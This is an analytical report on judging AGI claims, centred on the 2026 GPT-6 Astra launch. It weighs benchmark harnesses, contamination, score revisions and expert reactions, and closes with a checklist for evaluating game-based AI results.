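2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
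4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
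10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage will give $20,000. Some tailoring to individual tasks is allowed, but the tasks must not require ten completely separate systems. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

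Neither has announced a result, and the deadline is still more than a year away. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the fourth task, Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that AI can solve original puzzles in an unfamiliar game. But the task's condition, "almost any new video game", is broader because it includes fast games that the player has to follow from moving images.

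Agreeing on a test early prevents either side from choosing the standard after seeing the result, but it does not remove the need for judgement. When Grace tried to decide whether Agent57 had met an Atari forecast, the forecast's wording sounded precise but still left considerable doubt. Marcus and Brundage deal with this problem by giving a panel of judges broad discretion, which will be most necessary for the tasks about books and screenplays.

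*hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post of forecasts for the year, uses a more modest test. It gives AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026, without special training and with only a generic harness. Success would be easier to check than a Nobel-worthy discovery but would be much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

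### One program, several verdicts

What AlphaZero's mastery of chess, shogi and Go shows about general AI depends on the yardstick:

| Yardstick | Verdict on AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Low for each trained network, which can play only its own game; higher for the learning program |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Little built-in knowledge, but a vast amount of practice |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | "Superhuman", the highest level, but narrow |
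| OpenAI's Charter | No direct evidence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Close to 0%, since it cannot read or speak |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Strong at one kind of problem, below the human median on most abilities |

Universal intelligence has two entries because its formula does not specify whether the agent is the finished chess network or the learning program that produced it. If the agent is the finished network, AlphaZero is in much the same position as Deep Blue. The learning program deserves more credit, but it needed the rules, which most of Legg and Hutter's environments would not provide. MuZero, which does not need to be given the rules, would do better.

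Efficiency in play can also be mistaken for efficiency in learning. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. But Chollet's measure concerns the practice that produced the skill, and AlphaZero needed far more practice than humans do. He also wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had found any use outside board games. MuZero and AlphaProof have since extended the method beyond board games, though his remark still applies to the two original systems.

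Plaat gives the most favourable verdict, calling AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. He is comparing it with earlier game programs such as Deep Blue, which developers had to design separately for each game. By that standard AlphaZero is general, because one design learns chess, shogi and Go. These games differ in size, with about 10⁷¹ possible positions in shogi and 10⁴⁷ in chess.

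Morris and colleagues call the same program, AlphaZero, narrow because they compare it with the full range of things people do. The two judgements are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. AlphaZero deserves much more credit by some standards than by others, but it does not come close to general AI by any of them.

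## How did outsiders judge the 2026 claim that the AGI era had begun?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The main results OpenAI published that day included a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Over the next few days, journalists, academics, a testing company and the benchmark's makers examined the claim or the scores behind it.

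### What Brockman said and what OpenAI published

Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which he also said "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves. He was giving a personal opinion, not a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

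OpenAI was more careful in writing, and its launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

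The two executives disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since Siegler notes that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. But a company can hardly expect outsiders to treat a claim of AGI at a product launch as a scientific finding when its own chief executive considers AGI a marketing term.

In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman connected the start of the AGI era with computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. Games were not his main argument. He also said that AGI had arrived gradually instead of in the one big moment he had once predicted.

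Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He first posted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 of Nvidia's chips, then deleted the post and gave the number as 100,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, the sceptic who has a bet with Miles Brundage about AI's progress, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one, since his company sells the chips. According to Business Standard, he had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra's scores cannot have convinced him.

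Brockman then shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nobody can test a claim worded like this, because it no longer depends on what any particular model can do.

### 99.9% beside 7.8%

In its launch post, OpenAI listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from OpenAI's own harness, the provider adapter, which OpenAI mentioned in a footnote. The other two scores came from ARC Prize's standard harness.

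Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who co-wrote its July article about the harness, conceded in an online discussion on launch day that the comparison with Sol was "not apples-to-apples". He said OpenAI had no score for Sol on the hidden games with the newer harness, and guessed it would be about 30%. Sol's 38.3% in July came from the public games, which are easier.

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
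|---|---|---|---|
| Different harnesses, as OpenAI listed them | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| OpenAI's harness for both | About 30% (estimate) | 99.9% | About 70 points |

The gain is very large by any measure. But if Sanders's estimate is right, the harness accounts for between 22 and 37 of the 92 points. The lower figure is how much the harness would help Sol, and the higher is how much it helped Astra.

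Journalists made mistakes in both directions. Fortune added a clarification about the test conditions to Forlini's launch article the next day, but the article still gives Astra's score with the standard harness as 66%. ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%, though according to TNW, François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, used the 66% figure in a post.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a later assessment, misleadingly says that rival developers cannot use the harness behind the 99.9%. The harness relies on documented features that any customer can switch on, and other companies have equivalents for their own models, so rivals could have had the same kind of help. The problem was that OpenAI compared Astra with models that had not had it.

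TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. If Nvidia made the harness for this benchmark, the result does not put Opus 5 on a par with Astra, because Chollet had ruled out that kind of help in July.

### Who ran the tests

ARC Prize ran both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 tests itself, on games it had kept from developers. OpenAI's launch text quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, but omits the foundation's statement, published the same day, that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Both statements fairly reflect the foundation's view, so the launch text alone gives a one-sided impression of it.

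OpenAI ran most of the tests of its own models and published the highest score from across the effort settings. On ARC-AGI-3, scores varied little between settings with OpenAI's harness but greatly with the standard one. With the standard harness, the best score is therefore a much poorer guide for customers using other settings.

OpenAI also used private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. One measured how often the model hallucinates, or makes things up, and gave a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not include the number of questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% on its own test. Astra seems to have improved on both tests, but a hallucination rate means very little without a description of the test.

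Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts had been able to try the model before the launch but sceptics had not, and that early excitement about new models often fades.

### Were the tasks unseen?

The ARC-AGI-3 games were hidden, but OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar ones, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. Chollet had expected a leading model to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it, and Astra took about six months. This could mean that AI improved faster than he expected, that OpenAI trained for this kind of game, or both.

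OpenAI's cybersecurity results show how much scores can change on a new test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that these flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser dating from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%.

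Contamination may not explain the whole drop. Some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and a limit on the number of turns held Sol back. But the perfect score on the older version overstated what Astra could do with new flaws. The same check would work for games if testers wrote new ones after a company had finished training a model, then compared the model's scores on the new and older games.

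### The human baseline and the bill

Business Standard reported that Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but these figures come from different runs. The 99.9% is from a run at high reasoning effort, while the 96% is from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%.

Business Standard also loosely described the baseline as the typical human tester, which understated Astra's result. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player.

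OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions and with what tools. ARC Prize can answer these questions about its own test, but nobody has answered them for OpenAI's definition.

The higher-scoring run also cost less. ARC Prize paid $18,817 for the 99.9% run, which used OpenAI's harness, and $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text by which companies charge) with OpenAI's harness and finished about 3.7 times faster.

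Even so, each game cost ARC Prize far more with Astra than with a human tester. The foundation also estimated the cost of powering a tester's brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Testers' pay is a fairer comparison, though, because the price of a commercial model also covers computers, buildings and staff.

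Cost matters more in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol on a broad set of tests, because OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra, though Astra used fewer tokens.

### Figures that changed after publication

Fortune's reporter compared archived copies of the launch post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m., taken it down and put it back with different numbers. The company first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

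| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

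FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench Professional tests medical work. OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates.

Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions to get the best score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because companies are usually adjusting the model and the test conditions until the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

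Chen's explanation fits most of the changes. OpenAI reversed several of them, and the HealthBench revision helped a rival. But Fable 5.1's mathematics score moved by almost ten points even though Anthropic's model presumably stayed the same. A gap of a few points between two companies' models therefore deserves little weight.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch to 99.9% in the published post. These scores match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine score with a slightly higher one.

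### Did the ability appear outside games?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so tests of office tasks are more relevant to it than games. The launch post included several:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
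| AutomationBench | Business tasks with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | – | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra was better at practical work, but the improvement was uneven and mostly much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Its score on AutomationBench more than doubled, but it failed more than half of the test. On OSWorld 2.0, it was only seven points ahead of Sol, though it took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. OpenAI did not list human scores for any of these tests, so the results do not show whether Astra outperforms people at work, which the Charter's definition requires.

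Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, its test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also lost ground in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, but improved at long knowledge-work tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. A company can have innocent reasons for leaving out a test, but this one would have provided the kind of evidence the Charter's definition called for.

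Live Science wrote that Artificial Analysis's findings contradicted OpenAI's, but OpenAI's own table included the almost unchanged Intelligence Index and the weak result on Humanity's Last Exam. The launch post therefore showed that Astra's gains were uneven, although OpenAI put its best results at the top.

OpenAI also showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court. Such demonstrations are good evidence that a model can do a task at least once, but they don't show how often it fails.

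### What the specialists concluded

ARC Prize was impressed but did not accept that the AGI era had begun. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part of that definition on one kind of puzzle, which leaves most human skills untested.

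Marcus called Astra impressive on launch day and said that several reports suggested a genuine advance. For almost a decade he had argued that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent a situation as explicit objects and rules. He was delighted that Astra wrote such models while playing, but he thought the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

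In the same post he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Three days later, replying to Huang, he conceded that Astra might succeed at one or two of them, but the bet requires eight. He still concluded that Astra fell short of AGI by conventional definitions, and he accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", without evidence or a definition.

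Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes that the ten tasks are a proposal by Marcus and Brundage rather than an accepted standard. The consultancy Forrester disagreed with Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It objected that he had helped write a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, then judged Astra by a list that includes feats closer to superintelligence.

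Forrester is right about the list, because very few people could win a Pulitzer Prize or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel. A system could match a well-educated adult and still fail the bet, so a low score is not strong evidence against general AI. But Forrester's objection does not establish that Astra is AGI. That would take a broad comparison with ordinary adults, and Astra has no official score under the definition Marcus helped to write.

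Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", the ability to reason about and adapt to new problems. He was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He gave no example to support this prediction, but anyone with access to the model can test it.

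Johnson made the more basic objection that nobody has a definition of AGI stable enough to judge Astra against, and that even a very high score cannot establish that a system belongs to "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". If she is right, neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra is AGI. Her argument is a good reason to ask which abilities a system has rather than whether it is AGI.

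### The case for Brockman's claim

The strongest part of Brockman's case is that one model did many different things well. Astra played unfamiliar games, operated engineering software and helped produce new mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. Very few people could do this mathematical work, and it doesn't depend on how ARC Prize scores puzzles.

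Defenders also have a good reply to the complaint about the harness, which is that the human players kept their memory between moves too. Sanders said the harness used the default settings of ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score better reflects what customers get.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted just before the launch, the interviewer asked whether AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman thought it didn't matter much whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to their needs. He was struck by how far models had got by writing things down.

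This is weaker support for the 99.9% than it seems, because the standard harness already lets a model take notes. Astra's lower score with that harness shows how much the model relied on reasoning that it left out of its notes.

The defence of the harness justifies the claim that Astra learned ARC Prize's games at least as efficiently as the people who solved them. Together with its mathematics results, this is good evidence that Astra was a major advance in several areas. But Brockman's larger claim depends on how well Astra does everyday work, and there the launch results were mixed and included no human scores for comparison.

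### Checks for any game result

These questions apply as well to an Atari average or a Pokémon run as they do to ARC-AGI-3:

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and by what definition? | Debating a statement too vague to be wrong |
| Who ran the test, and which runs did they publish? | Taking a developer's best attempt for a typical result |
| Were the games new to the system, and how similar were the ones it trained on? | Taking memory or rehearsal for learning |
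| Did every system have the same harness and settings? | Crediting a model with help from the software around it |
| Who were the human players, and how did the testers summarise their scores? | Reading "above human level" as "better than anyone" |
| How much practice, time and money did the score take? | Taking a huge budget for quick learning |
| Has anyone corrected the figure since? | Repeating an old number, or trusting a gap smaller than the corrections |
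| Did the same system improve at tasks outside games? | Taking skill at games for general ability |
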